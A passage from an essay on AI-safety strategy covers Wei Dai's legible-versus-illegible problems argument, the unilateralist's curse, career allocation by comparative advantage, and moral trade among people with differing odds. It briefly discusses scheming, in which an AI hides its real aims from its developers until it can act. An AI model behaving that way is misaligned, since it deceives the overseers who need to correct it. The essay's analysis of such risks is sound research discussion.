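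Human enhancement could lower the odds of regulating AI if a bitter dispute over it drew attention away from AI or kept countries from agreeing on rules. Smarter people might also speed up research more than regulation, because regulators have to explain the danger, negotiate and give people time to change their minds, and hardly anyone now alive would get much enhancement. Enhancement might also help AI development more than alignment. Developers can run many experiments in parallel and combine the results, so they can use large numbers of moderately gifted people. Alignment researchers can't yet experiment on the systems that worry them most, and each has to master the known obstacles before making progress, so they gain mainly from a few extraordinary colleagues. AI companies might even hurry to finish before the enhanced generation could replace or stop them.

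A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* doubted that intelligence is what humanity lacks. The commenter estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, a figure they later lowered, and said that almost none of them do anything about the risk from AI. Benson-Tilsen's list and this objection deserve little weight from someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, because enhanced children would still be at school when it arrived. But the controversy could begin as soon as a clinic announced the first birth.

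### Problems that leaders can see

The most far-reaching argument for undercutting concerns safety research itself. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, made it in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Its steps are:

1. Company leaders and policymakers can see and understand some safety problems, which Dai calls legible, but not others, which he calls illegible.
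2. They are unlikely to deploy an AI, or to let others deploy it, while a problem they can see appears unsolved.
3. They may well go ahead despite a problem they cannot see.
4. Solving a visible problem therefore brings deployment forward, which leaves less time to solve the hidden ones.

Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems does little to reduce the risk of extinction and may increase it, much as making AI more capable does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a visible problem will take five years to solve, a hidden one will take four, and leaders will deploy AI as soon as the visible one is solved. Both problems will then be solved before deployment. But if extra researchers solve the visible problem in three years, leaders will deploy a year before the hidden one is solved.

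On this argument, the best work is making hidden problems visible. Dai thinks that succeeding at this is almost as good as solving the problems, because leaders will then wait. Work on a particular problem can also go from helpful to harmful. Once leaders understand a problem they used to overlook, solving it removes a reason for delay, so researchers should consider moving to a more obscure one.

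Dai's examples of visible problems include models that help terrorists build biological weapons or say they want to exterminate humanity. He gave no examples of hidden problems in the post because he expected most readers to dismiss them, but he listed some in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* days later. One hidden problem he has raised elsewhere is that the first very powerful AI might reason badly about questions whose answers nobody can quickly check, such as those in philosophy.

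Dai had the idea while trying to work out why he felt bad about Carlsmith joining Anthropic, even though he had long wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety. In a comment on *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, he concluded more generally that alignment work at AI companies is almost by definition work on visible problems, but he allowed exceptions, such as people who make hidden problems visible to their colleagues. He hoped Carlsmith would do some of that work.

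This affects whether to spread people across all the bets. In a later exchange, someone said that every option was bad and that they knew no better plan than a portfolio of desperate strategies. Dai replied that he used to support such a portfolio but now thought it unsafe, because some of the strategies could make things worse, beyond using up effort. The portfolio would have to leave a lot out. He thought it safer to pursue a pause in AI development, better public reasoning, and work to reveal or solve hidden problems, so he would keep the halt bet and part of the lab-influence bet.

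Dai also sees a danger in campaigning on a single visible problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute mostly warns that a misaligned AI would take over. If a company announced a breakthrough in alignment, the public and policymakers would see no reason left to hold back, even though other problems remained.

### Replies to Dai

Many replies to *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* deny that leaders hold back even when they can see a problem. One commenter recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought that competition would lead companies to deploy a system with an obvious 20 percent chance of catastrophe. A third thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because its description of how Claude should behave was poor. Without Carlsmith's work on it, that commenter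 argued, the description would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as fast.

Dai answered that people can restate his argument to cover only the problems that would stop a release. The logic then holds, but it applies to much less work. The restatement also weakens his advice, because if leaders ignore the problems they already see, showing them more will not make them wait.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives his second premise some support. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, so at least one company sometimes waits. Its 11-day training pause in September also fits the rest of the argument, since any problems nobody had noticed did not prolong it. But these were delays of days or months at one company, and they don't show that leaders would wait years for a solution to a harder problem.

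Another critic accepted that leaders might wait and asked whether waiting would be worth it. They discussed scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from its developers until it can act on them. They thought that replacing scheming models with honest ones would do much more good than replacing honest models with a temporary pause. Suppose, with invented values, that a world full of scheming models is worth 0, a world full of honest ones 10, and a pause to solve scheming 12, because it also gives people time to find hidden problems. Solving scheming now is worth 10. Leaving it unsolved is worth 12 multiplied by the chance that leaders would pause. That is better only if the chance is above 83 percent, and few alignment pessimists would put it that high.

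Dai still suspected that solving scheming might do net harm, but he was not certain enough to discourage anyone from working on it. He thought gathering evidence of scheming was clearly good. His critic added that people could deal with many other problems later, when society would be more capable. Dai replied that nobody will be able to go back and choose a different first AI.

Visibility also comes in degrees. If leaders partly understand a problem, work on solving it may also produce the demonstrations that make it fully clear to them. Dai himself notes an argument, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that researchers sometimes have to solve a visible problem before they can solve an obscure one. For example, aligning today's models may teach researchers skills they will need to align superhuman ones. A commenter went further and argued that the best time to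 work on a danger is just after it becomes visible, when researchers can finally reproduce it in experiments.

One commenter distrusted any argument that people should avoid a clear improvement because others will respond to it badly. Dai pointed out that the usual case against making AI more capable has the same form, since a more capable system does harm only if somebody deploys it too soon or fails to secure it. That is a fair answer to anyone who already accepts that case, as most pessimists do.

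The remaining argument is strongest where a company has promised not to release a model until it passes a particular test. Someone who helps the model pass removes a real barrier to release, and should ask what else people could have found during the delay. The argument gives little reason to stop most other lab work, including finding new failures.

### One project, two verdicts

Even people who agree about how much one bet undercuts another can disagree about whether a project is worth doing. Suppose, in an invented case, that a safety project at an AI company would add 0.2 percentage points to the chance that lab influence succeeds. By making the company look responsible, it would also cut the halt's chance by a twentieth. Its net value is

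0.2 − (halt's chance ÷ 20)

A campaigner who gives the halt an 8 percent chance sees a loss of a twentieth of that, or 0.4 points, and a net loss of 0.2 points. A company researcher who gives the halt a 1 percent chance sees a loss of only 0.05 points and a net gain of 0.15. The project breaks even for someone who gives the halt a 4 percent chance.

The campaigner and the researcher can't settle whether the project helps by pooling their odds, because the answer depends on which average they use. The linear average, 4.5 percent, gives a net loss of 0.025 points, while the geometric average, 2.9 percent, gives a net gain of about 0.06 points. They still have to ask why their odds differ.

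They should also question the figure of one twentieth, which is a guess about how ministers react to reassuring news. If the true figure is one fortieth, even the campaigner sees no net loss. Small changes in a number nobody has measured can reverse the verdict, so a group should hesitate to condemn a project because of a table whose entries rest mostly on argument. It is often easier to change the project than to settle the number. If the researcher published the results with a plain list of the dangers the project did not address, the company would get less credit for it and the odds of a halt would probably fall by less.

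### The unilateralist's curse

The researcher does not need the campaigner's permission to start. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied what happens when any member of a group can go ahead with a project alone. All members want what is best for everyone, but each makes some error in judging its value. If each acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

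Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have released rabbits into the wild, but one person's mistake was enough to cause widespread damage. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin brought in a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The mathematics is short. Suppose a project's true value is −1 and people's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A judge wrongly approves the project if their error is greater than +1, which has a probability *p* of 16 percent. If *n* people judge independently, the chance that at least one approves is

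1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

That is 58 percent with five judges and 82 percent with ten. In the earlier group of 27 it would be 99 percent, even though nobody is selfish and the average judgement is correct.

The chance rises this fast only if the judges' errors are independent. If ten judges split into two groups of five, and everyone in a group has the same opinion, there are only two independent judgements, and the chance is 29 percent. A close-knit community therefore suffers less from the curse than its size suggests, but it also has fewer people who would notice a mistake.

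Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which any member can block a project that needs everybody. For example, a treaty may fail because one necessary country refuses to ratify it. If a halt were really worth +1 and needed five governments, each making errors of the same size, the chance that at least one wrongly refused would be 58 percent. The same errors that start too many lab projects could therefore prevent a good treaty. Real governments also refuse for selfish reasons, which the model leaves out.

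Some projects need this caution more than others. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, argues that institutions often catch mistakes before they do harm. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials test for them. An entrepreneur with a bad idea mostly loses money. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three. A safety researcher who publishes an ordinary method for testing models is in much the same position as the chemist, but a researcher whose work clears a dangerous model for release is not, because that mistake may be impossible to undo.

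### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone, and they compare several ways of doing it. The figures below follow from their model with five judges:

| Rule | Harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Good project (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 58% | over 99% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
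| Each acts only on an estimate above 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All act on their average estimate | 1% | 99% |

Sharing information works best in the model, where the judges can average what they know. In practice, talking takes time, and the people able to start a project may not know about each other. Sometimes the information is dangerous to share. People often keep disagreeing after they have heard all the evidence, as many who argue about the halt have done.

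Someone who can't consult the others can still ask what it would mean to be the only person in favour. Experienced bidders do something similar when they offer less than they think an item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate a judge should require before acting, assuming that the true values of projects vary around zero as much as the judges' errors do. Each judge should require an estimate of 0.54 if there are two judges and 1 if there are four. The table's threshold of 1.13 for five judges comes from the same calculation. Judges can do this without discussion, but they have to know roughly how many others could act and trust them to be equally cautious.

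*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* extends this reasoning. A judge who favours a project knows that their choice matters only if everybody else stays out. If the others stay out because they disapprove, this judge is probably wrong and should stay out too. But if everyone follows that advice, staying out no longer shows disapproval, and the judge should go ahead after all. Judges who approve can escape this circle by acting only some of the time. With 15 judges who are each right 75 percent of the time, a judge who approves should act with a probability of about 15 percent.

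By the post's formula, a harmful project then goes ahead 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if everyone who approves acts. The group also misses 18 percent of the good projects. A majority vote of the same 15 people goes wrong less than 2 percent of the time, so consulting the others works better than each person allowing for their own fallibility alone.

For people who still disagree after talking, Bostrom and colleagues suggest deference, where members keep their own opinions but let somebody else decide ("comply in action, defy in thought"). Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person choose, would remove the unilateralist's curse, although the group would be left with that person's errors. Deferring to existing laws and customs is easier to agree on, but a safety researcher can't learn from any law whether a project will weaken a treaty campaign. The group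 can also vote, or each member can imagine a vote and act only if they expect a majority to approve. An imaginary vote helps less when people overestimate how many others agree with them.

Holding a vote also means deciding who can take part. If only those able to carry out a project can vote, people who thought it a bad idea and never acquired the means have no say. For a lab project, this would exclude campaigners who refused to work at AI companies because they think them dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone a project affects, or to everyone competent to judge it, but don't settle on either. They also see a case for excluding anyone who intends to go ahead whatever the result.

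A vote doesn't measure how much is at stake for each side. If 14 of the 27 people put the chance of the halt at 1 percent and 13 put it at 8 percent, the lab project in the invented case wins by one vote, although the average estimate of the project's value is slightly negative. A group that has already written down its members' odds can average their estimates instead, with no extra work.

### When the majority is wrong

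Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal that people defer to their peers. Under that rule, Daniel Ellsberg would not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, because most of the officials with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* presses the objection much harder. It points out that Bostrom and colleagues conceded in a 2013 draft that the rule might have required Galileo to obey the Church, but left this out of the published version.

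Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right and forget the rest. They add that a wider vote, including outsiders, might have supported Ellsberg. Even if acting alone has done more good than harm in the past, they suggest this may be because people used to be much too obedient, and the curse happened to offset that. Science now rewards originality, so they think the curse may be more dangerous than it was.

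That last reply may be right about science in general, but a community of a few thousand people who share offices, funders and friends can still conform too much. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023), which models how scientists influence each other, accepts that copying people makes sense when they might know something you don't. But it finds that conformity can affect a scientific community's beliefs in complicated ways, sometimes for the worse. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* imagined a population in which 90 percent take their opinion from one guru. The guru's opinion wins every vote, even if the other 10 percent follow many different teachers and all agree that the guru is wrong. A group should therefore discount copied opinions before it defers to a majority, just as it should before pooling odds.

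Deference also favours whatever is already happening. In the model, a project that nobody starts is worth zero, so the only harm caution can do is to prevent good projects. An alignment pessimist would not call inaction safe, because they expect catastrophe unless somebody changes the world's course. A rule that requires majority support for anything new lets the AI race continue while its critics look for votes. Company safety staff outnumber halt campaigners, so a vote of everyone in the field might well approve the lab projects that campaigners fear and reject the campaigns that company staff find divisive.

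These objections are weaker when deference limits what people do but not what they say. A campaigner who loses a vote on a lab project can still argue against it, and if it goes badly the group will have heard why. But sometimes the disputed action is speech. An employee who finds evidence that a model is dangerous, and whose managers want to keep that evidence secret, is in much the same position as Ellsberg. A vote among colleagues with access to the evidence would probably go against publishing, partly because many of the people most worried about the company have left or never joined. The employee would do better to imagine a vote that included outside evaluators, officials and the people the model could harm.

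## Assigning people by comparative advantage and trading across different odds

After a group has dropped or changed the projects that would harm its other bets, it has to decide who does the remaining work. People differ in both their skills and their beliefs. The decision is easier when members agree about the odds, because the group then has to consider only their skills.

### Three people who agree about the odds

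Suppose each bet has one job to fill, and a policy analyst, a geneticist and an engineer are looking for work. The table gives invented figures for how much each person would produce in a year. One unit is the same small increase in the chance of a good outcome, whichever bet it comes from.

| | Halt | Enhancement | Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy analyst | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Geneticist | 3 | 5 | 2 |
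| Engineer | 7 | 3 | 8 |

Three people can fill three jobs in six ways. The best puts the analyst on the halt, the geneticist on enhancement and the engineer in a lab, which produces 6 + 5 + 8 = 19 units. The engineer is better at halt work than the analyst, so a halt campaign that hired the strongest applicant would choose her. But if she and the analyst swapped jobs, the halt would gain one unit and the lab would lose five, lowering the total to 15.

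The analyst has a comparative advantage in halt work because he gives up less lab work for each unit of it than the engineer does. The engineer gives up 8/7 (about 1.14) units of lab work per unit of halt work, while the analyst gives up 3/6 (0.5). A larger group can rank its members by this ratio and assign them to halt work in order, starting with whoever gives up the least lab work.

With these figures the engineer also produces more in a lab than on the halt, so she could choose correctly without considering anyone else. If she would instead produce 9 units on the halt, the best assignment still puts her in the lab, even though she would produce less there. That assignment still totals 19 units, while sending her to the halt and the analyst to the lab would total 17. 80,000 Hours therefore tells people to compare themselves with the other job seekers, instead of looking for a job that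 nobody else would take.

The number of jobs also matters. If the campaign could hire both the analyst and an engineer who produces 9 units there, the group should send both to the campaign and leave the lab job empty, for a total of 20 units. Scarce jobs also make it easier for people with different odds to agree. With the figures in the table and one job per bet, the engineer should replace the analyst only if a unit of halt work is worth at least five units of lab work. If the campaign can hire both, the engineer should go there once a unit of halt work is worth just 14 percent more than a unit of lab work, so colleagues who disagree slightly about the odds will disagree about where to send her.

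### Motivation, hiring and changes of mind

The table assumes that people work equally well wherever the group assigns them. If the engineer dislikes the company and produces only 4 units there, the total falls to 15, the same as if she and the analyst swapped jobs. So with one job per bet, the group should move her only if she would lose more than half her productivity at the company. If the campaign has room for both of them, the group should move her if she would lose more than an eighth.

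A group can recommend a job, but an employer decides who gets it. An AI company may turn down someone who has publicly called for a ban on its product, so the people it hires will tend to be less worried about catastrophe than those the group would have picked. The engineer can allow for this by applying before she starts campaigning, since a year of speeches against the industry would probably count against her. Hiding her views would be dishonest, and if the company found out, it would have reason to distrust everyone else from her community.

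After she starts, neither the company nor the group can see everything she does. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. Someone hired to pursue another person's aims has slightly different aims, and nobody can watch closely enough to correct the difference. 80,000 Hours gives the example of divorce lawyers, who are paid by the hour and often find small ways to prolong the dispute. The engineer's group has even less control, because it doesn't pay her and can't read her confidential work. It may never learn whether the monitoring system she built catches dangerous behaviour or mainly helps the company win customers.

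Her views may also change. Carlsmith worried about this before he joined Anthropic. Suppose, with another invented number, that in each year after the first there is a 10 percent chance that the engineer comes round to the company's view of the risk and stops contributing. Her expected output over five years is

8 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) ≈ 32.8

Without the change of mind, her work at the lab would produce 40 units. Five years of campaigning would produce 35, so this much drift makes campaigning the better choice if the campaign has room for her. If each bet has only one job, she should still go to the lab, because the analyst would produce so little there.

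An insider who becomes less worried may have seen good evidence or may have absorbed her colleagues' opinions, and the group cannot easily tell which from outside. She can help by writing down, before she starts the job, what she expects to find and what would make her leave. If her views change later, her friends can ask which of those things happened.

### Two people with different odds

Now suppose that people disagree about the odds. Rina and Omar both want to prevent a catastrophe and care about nothing else when choosing a job. Rina thinks a halt is much more likely to succeed than lab work, so she values a unit of halt work at 3 and a unit of lab work at 1. But she has technical training and would produce 2 units in a lab or only 1 on the halt. Omar thinks lab work is much more likely to succeed, so he values it at 3 and halt work at 1, but he would produce only 1 unit in a lab or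 2 on the halt.

If each backs their favourite, the halt and the labs get one unit each. That is worth 3 + 1 = 4 by Rina's odds and also 4 by Omar's. If they swap, each bet gets two units, and both value the result at 8. The table shows all four possibilities, with Rina's value first.

| | Omar stays in a lab | Omar moves to the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Rina stays on the halt | 4, 4 | 9, 3 |
| Rina moves to a lab | 3, 9 | 8, 8 |

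Rina does better by her own odds if she stays in a lab, whatever Omar does. If he stays, staying gives her 4 and moving gives her 3. If he moves to the halt, staying gives her 9 and moving gives her 8. The same is true for Omar, so both stay and each gets 4, though each would get 8 if both moved.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. In 80,000 Hours' version, the police hold two bank robbers in separate cells. If both keep quiet, they go free and split a million dollars, but each does better by informing on the other, so both inform and get five years in prison. Rina and Omar each stay because, by their own odds, staying makes the world safer, whereas the robbers act out of self-interest.

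The dilemma doesn't always arise. Let *v* be how many times as much each person values a unit of work on their favourite bet as a unit on the other's, and let *r* be how many times as much work they produce on the other's bet as on their own. Swapping multiplies the work on both bets by *r*, so it helps whenever *r* is above 1. If *r* is also above *v*, each person expects to do more good by moving, so both will move without a deal. They need a deal only when *r* is between 1 and *v*, as it is here, where *r* is 2 and *v* is 3. The further apart people's odds are, the wider this range is, and the more good swaps they will miss if they never talk.

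### Leaving shared work to others

People can also miss a gain when their skills are the same. Suppose a halt campaigner and a lab researcher can each spend a year on their favourite bet, which is worth 5 by their own odds and nothing by the other's. Each could instead spend the year building tools to measure how fast a company is training its models, which treaty inspectors and company safety staff could both use. Both people value a year of this work at 4, whoever does it. Each gets 5 if both work on their favourite bets and 8 if both build tools. But if only one builds tools, the toolmaker gets 4 and the other gets 9, so neither starts building them.

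This is free riding: benefiting from shared work while leaving it to others. Economists usually explain it by selfishness, as when everybody wants clean air and nobody wants to pay for it. Among altruists, disagreement about what does the most good is enough to cause it. The usual advice to look for neglected work can make it worse, because everyone sees that other people value the tools too and expects someone else to build them.

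Cooperation doesn't always leave people better off, though. If two people each value work on their favourite project at 10 and work on the tools at 1, they get 2 each when both build tools, and it would take more than ten toolmakers for each to get more than 10. A halt campaigner who thinks everything else is nearly useless has little reason to join a shared project unless it is very large.

The waste is greater when people's efforts cancel out. If halt campaigners pay for events to recruit people away from lab work, and lab researchers pay for events to win them back, both groups may end up with the same number of people as before and less money.

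### Ord's moral trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. In Ord's example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul gives 10 percent of his income to fight poverty but doesn't think animals matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for a cause they care about less, and each thinks the world is better as a result.

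Moral trade can work even between opponents. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. If the gifts would cancel out, both prefer to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The deal can still work if they disagree somewhat about whose campaign is more effective. If each thinks their own side uses money twice as well, each sees the two political gifts as a net gain of $500 for their side. Each should then accept the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign. Halt campaigners and company supporters who plan to pay for opposing advertisements could make the same calculation about a research project they both value.

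Whether someone accepts a deal depends on the default option, which is what would happen without the deal. Ord draws a graph on which each possible outcome is a point, placed by its value to each of two people. Since either can refuse, they can agree only on outcomes that both prefer to the default. For Rina and Omar, the default is worth 4 to each and the swap is worth 8 to each, so both prefer the swap. Omar would refuse to move alone, because that would leave him with 3.

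A side payment can make a deal acceptable to someone who would otherwise refuse it. Suppose no lab will hire Rina, so the only possible change is for Omar to move to the halt, which he would refuse without a side payment. Rina had planned a donation that would pay for one unit of halt work. If she gives it to lab work instead, she loses 2 by her odds and Omar gains 2 by his. The result is worth 7 to Rina and 5 to Omar, on the scale where the default is worth 4 to each. When two people could do more by working together on either person's project, Ord also suggests that they take turns or toss a coin. How they divide the gain depends on how they bargain.

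### When the difference is moral

Rina and Omar's swap is what Ord calls "regular trade", since they have the same goal and differ only in beliefs and skills. He gives a similar example of two charity directors who exchange a car for a website redesign. Their moral views may differ, but the trade depends on their different needs. Rina and Omar gain because each is more productive at the other's favourite bet. If both valued every unit at 2, the swap would still double the total from 4 to 8, and they would make it without a deal. They need a promise because they disagree about the odds.

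A belief-based trade is worthwhile because the two sides assign different probabilities. Suppose Omar expects superintelligence by 2029 and Rina doesn't expect it before 2040. Rina could give Omar this year's donation budget to spend on lab work, and in return he would promise twice as much for the halt in 2032. Omar expects the money he promises to be useless by then, while Rina expects to double hers. Ord notes that much stock-market trading similarly happens because buyers and sellers disagree about future prices.

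Some differences among alignment pessimists are moral, such as how much weight to give future generations when judging a long halt. A religious supporter of the halt may also think it wrong to engineer children, whatever the benefits. In a moral trade, an enhancement supporter could promise to keep enhancement out of a joint campaign, and the religious supporter could promise not to lobby against embryo selection during the same period.

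In such deals, people should offer whatever is easiest for them to give and matters most to the other person. Pelc's *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* describes this as comparative advantage applied to morals. In Pelc's example, a vegetarian with no views about software promises to use only open-source programs, and an open-source enthusiast who doesn't mind what he eats gives up meat. Similarly, a campaigner who thinks working for an AI company is always wrong can't offer to do so, but could offer money or introductions to lawmakers. Ord adds that people with strict rules may be easier to trade with, because others can rely on them to keep promises.

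### Will they do it, and would they have done it anyway?

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is lack of trust, and he distinguishes two kinds. Factual trust is confidence that the other person will do what they promised. Counterfactual trust is confidence that they would not have done it without the deal. A greengrocer's customers rarely need to worry about counterfactual trust, since they know they wouldn't have been given the vegetables for free.

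Factual trust is a particular problem for people who judge actions only by results. If Omar has moved and Rina then breaks her promise, the outcome is worth 9 by her odds instead of 8, so breaking it looks to her like doing good. Ord points out that most theories that judge actions this way would tell her to break it unless she would face a penalty or lose her reputation. Alignment pessimists who defend their choice of bet by its expected results should expect others to notice that the same reasoning could justify breaking a promise.

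In a career swap, Omar can easily check whether Rina has taken a lab job, but he can't as easily tell how hard she works at it. They can give each other a reason to keep the deal by renewing it every year. If Rina breaks it, she gains 1 in the first year, but if Omar then goes back to his lab, she gets 4 instead of 8 in the next. She therefore does better by keeping her promise if that gives the deal more than a one in four chance of lasting another year. They can also each put money in escrow, where a third party holds it and keeps it from anyone who breaks the deal. If Omar would discover a breach only a quarter of the time, Rina's deposit has to be worth more than 4 to her. If she forfeits it, the money should go to something she considers worthless, because she would mind the loss less if it went to lab work.

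Counterfactual trust, meaning trust that the other person would not have done the same thing without the deal, is harder. Omar is twice as productive on the halt, so he might have moved there anyway. Rina could then have stayed where she was and got 9, whereas the deal gives her 8 and raises his value from 3 to 8. So he has a reason to keep quiet about his plans, and he may not know himself what he would have done. Ord thinks the problem is smallest for deals that last about a year, between people who trust each other's honesty. But he also says it is serious among friends, who often want to help each other without being paid. Pessimists who know each other well and share a goal face the same problem.

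Suppose a donor offers to match donations, giving a dollar to enhancement for every dollar that somebody else gives to the halt. Receipts show that both have paid, but not whether either would have given the money anyway. *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), a blog post written after a talk by Ord, gives the example of someone who does a favour in return for a donation to a recommended charity, which the donor may already have been planning to make. Even a new gift can free other donors to spend their money elsewhere, which is harmless if they share the giver's aims but less welcome if they fund a bet the giver thinks is dangerous.

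**Promises not to attack another bet.** Halt campaigners might agree not to question the motives of company safety staff if those staff stop calling a halt naive. Each side can check what the other publishes, but not what the other's members tell a funder or a minister in private. It is also harder here than in the other two cases to know what people would have done without the deal, because they can threaten an attack they never intended to make. *Counterfactual Trust* compares this to a neighbour who proposes a second storey that would block someone's view of the sea. Paying the neighbour to drop the plan could benefit both if the neighbour really wants the extra floor, but the neighbour may have proposed it only to get paid. If campaigners start rewarding people for not attacking them, they can expect more threats.

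It would be better to treat basic courtesy as a norm that nobody gets paid for. 80,000 Hours suggests that communities encourage honesty and helpfulness and withhold help from people who break such norms. Any promise to be courteous should leave people free to point out mistakes. If a campaigner promises not to criticise a company's safeguards, everyone else may not find out that the safeguards don't work.

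Trading can also make people less honest about their odds. Someone who seems very committed to the halt can demand a larger payment to leave it, and Pelc notes that parties to a moral trade have an incentive to misrepresent how strongly they feel. If Rina exaggerates her odds to get a better deal, she also distorts any average of the group's odds. A group should therefore record its members' odds and job plans before anybody proposes a trade. The record also gives members some evidence of what the others would have done without a trade.

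### Trades people have made

The real trades that Ord and Pelc describe come from politics and conservation. In the 2000 US presidential election, some Ralph Nader supporters who preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush lived in states where the race between those two was close. They could agree to vote for Gore while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. This gave Gore a vote where it might affect the result without reducing Nader's total, since votes from every state counted equally towards the 5 percent he needed for federal funding. Websites matched thousands of people in 2000 and 2004. Several closed for fear of prosecution, but in 2007 a federal appeals court protected the practice. Because the ballot was secret, the traders had to trust each other to vote as agreed.

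Governments have made larger trades. In 1987 Conservation International, an environmental charity, bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia established protected areas in the Amazon in return. Pelc counts more than 140 such exchanges since then.

Repledge, a website planned for the 2012 election, would have matched donations to one main US party against donations to the other and sent the money to charity instead. It never completed a trade. Ord reports that the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on whether the plan was legal, and he presumes that legal doubts stopped it. According to Pelc, the commission eventually approved the plan, but the founder couldn't raise the estimated $2 million needed to run it.

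Lack of interest may not have been the problem. In 2024, Pelc asked 2,244 Americans whether they would redirect a $100 political gift to charity if an opponent did the same. About 86 percent agreed when the gifts were for political parties, and 73 percent when they were for campaigns over abortion. No money changed hands, so these figures probably overstate how many people would go through with it. When Pelc asked for their main concern, the most common answer was "none of the above", followed by distrust of the other person. People with stronger views were less willing to trade, which is discouraging for the AI safety community, whose members have built careers on their views.

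Most of these trades involved one vote or one payment, while a career swap lasts for years. Pessimists who want to try trading would do better to start with a single year's donations.

### When both parties approve for opposite reasons

A deal isn't necessarily good just because both parties approve of it. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben wanted the same treaty, but she wanted it because she thought it would end after ten years, and he wanted it because he thought it would be permanent. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases like this, where people prefer the same thing for conflicting reasons. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, illustrates the idea with two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

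Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some residents of the poor country expect the bridge to bring in so many goods and people that the old way of life will disappear, and they welcome this. The rest value that way of life and expect the bridge to add only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international organisation is willing to pay for it. Mongin argues that the organisation should give no weight to this agreement.

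Mongin argues that a preference is not in itself a reason. Someone deciding on behalf of others needs reasons, and can get them only from the reasons those people have. If those reasons conflict, everyone's agreement doesn't settle whether to build the bridge, though the conflict doesn't show that the bridge is a bad idea either. Mongin also shows that, in the standard model of rational choice, two people will agree for opposite reasons on infinitely many choices if their probabilities differ at all and they rank even one pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

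He considers a strict remedy, giving weight to unanimity only when people agree on how likely and how desirable the relevant outcomes are, but shows that even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Two people each privately draw a ball from an urn with few white balls. Each then says that they are unlikely to have drawn an even number of white balls between them, meaning zero or two. Anyone who hears both answers can infer that both people drew white, so the number is two. If the two had told each other what they thought, both would have changed their minds. People who work on different bets should likewise compare what they know before signing a deal.

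### The no-betting condition

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a milder test. Economists usually count a change as an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, by each person's own judgement. The proposal adds a requirement for cases where people have different beliefs. A change passes if:

1. Everybody it affects prefers it, given their own beliefs.
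2. There is at least one set of probabilities such that, if everybody held it, they would all still prefer the change.

In symbols, if *g* is the default, *f* is the change and *uᵢ* is how much person *i* values an outcome, there must be one set of probabilities *p*₀ over the possible states of the world *s* such that, for every person affected,

Σ *p*₀(*s*) · *uᵢ*(*f*(*s*)) > Σ *p*₀(*s*) · *uᵢ*(*g*(*s*))

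Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the condition with two deals. In the first, Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on whether the price of oil will be above $100 in a year. Ann thinks the probability is two-thirds and Bill thinks it is one-third, so both expect to gain. But one person's winnings are the other's losses, so they could not both expect to gain if they agreed on the probability, and the bet fails the condition. In the second, Agnes thinks her idea for a company has a 90 percent chance of success. Barry thinks the chance is only 30 percent, but he is willing to put up the money for half of the profit. They disagree even more than Ann and Bill, but both would still want the deal if they shared Agnes's 90 percent estimate, so it meets the condition.

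Rina and Omar's swap passes easily. It is worth 8 and the default is worth 4, whether both people use Rina's odds or Omar's. The swap is better than the default on any odds that give both bets some value, because it doubles the work on each.

A pure wager on which of two people is right fails because both can expect to gain only if they disagree about the odds. Suppose Rina gives a treaty by 2030 a 60 percent chance, Omar gives it 20 percent, and each bets $10,000 of their own spending money at even odds. Rina expects to win $2,000 on average, and Omar $6,000. If they shared a probability *p*, Rina's expected gain would be (2*p* − 1) × $10,000 and Omar's would be the negative of that, so they could not both expect to gain.

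Awkwardly, the no-betting condition cannot rule out any deal that people with exactly the same goal all want, though it can rule out a wager over private money. Suppose the loser of the bet had to donate the money to the winner's favourite work, and both Rina and Omar cared only about preventing a catastrophe. If Rina approves of the bet on her own odds, Omar would also approve of it on her odds, because he has the same goal. Her odds therefore satisfy the condition's second requirement.

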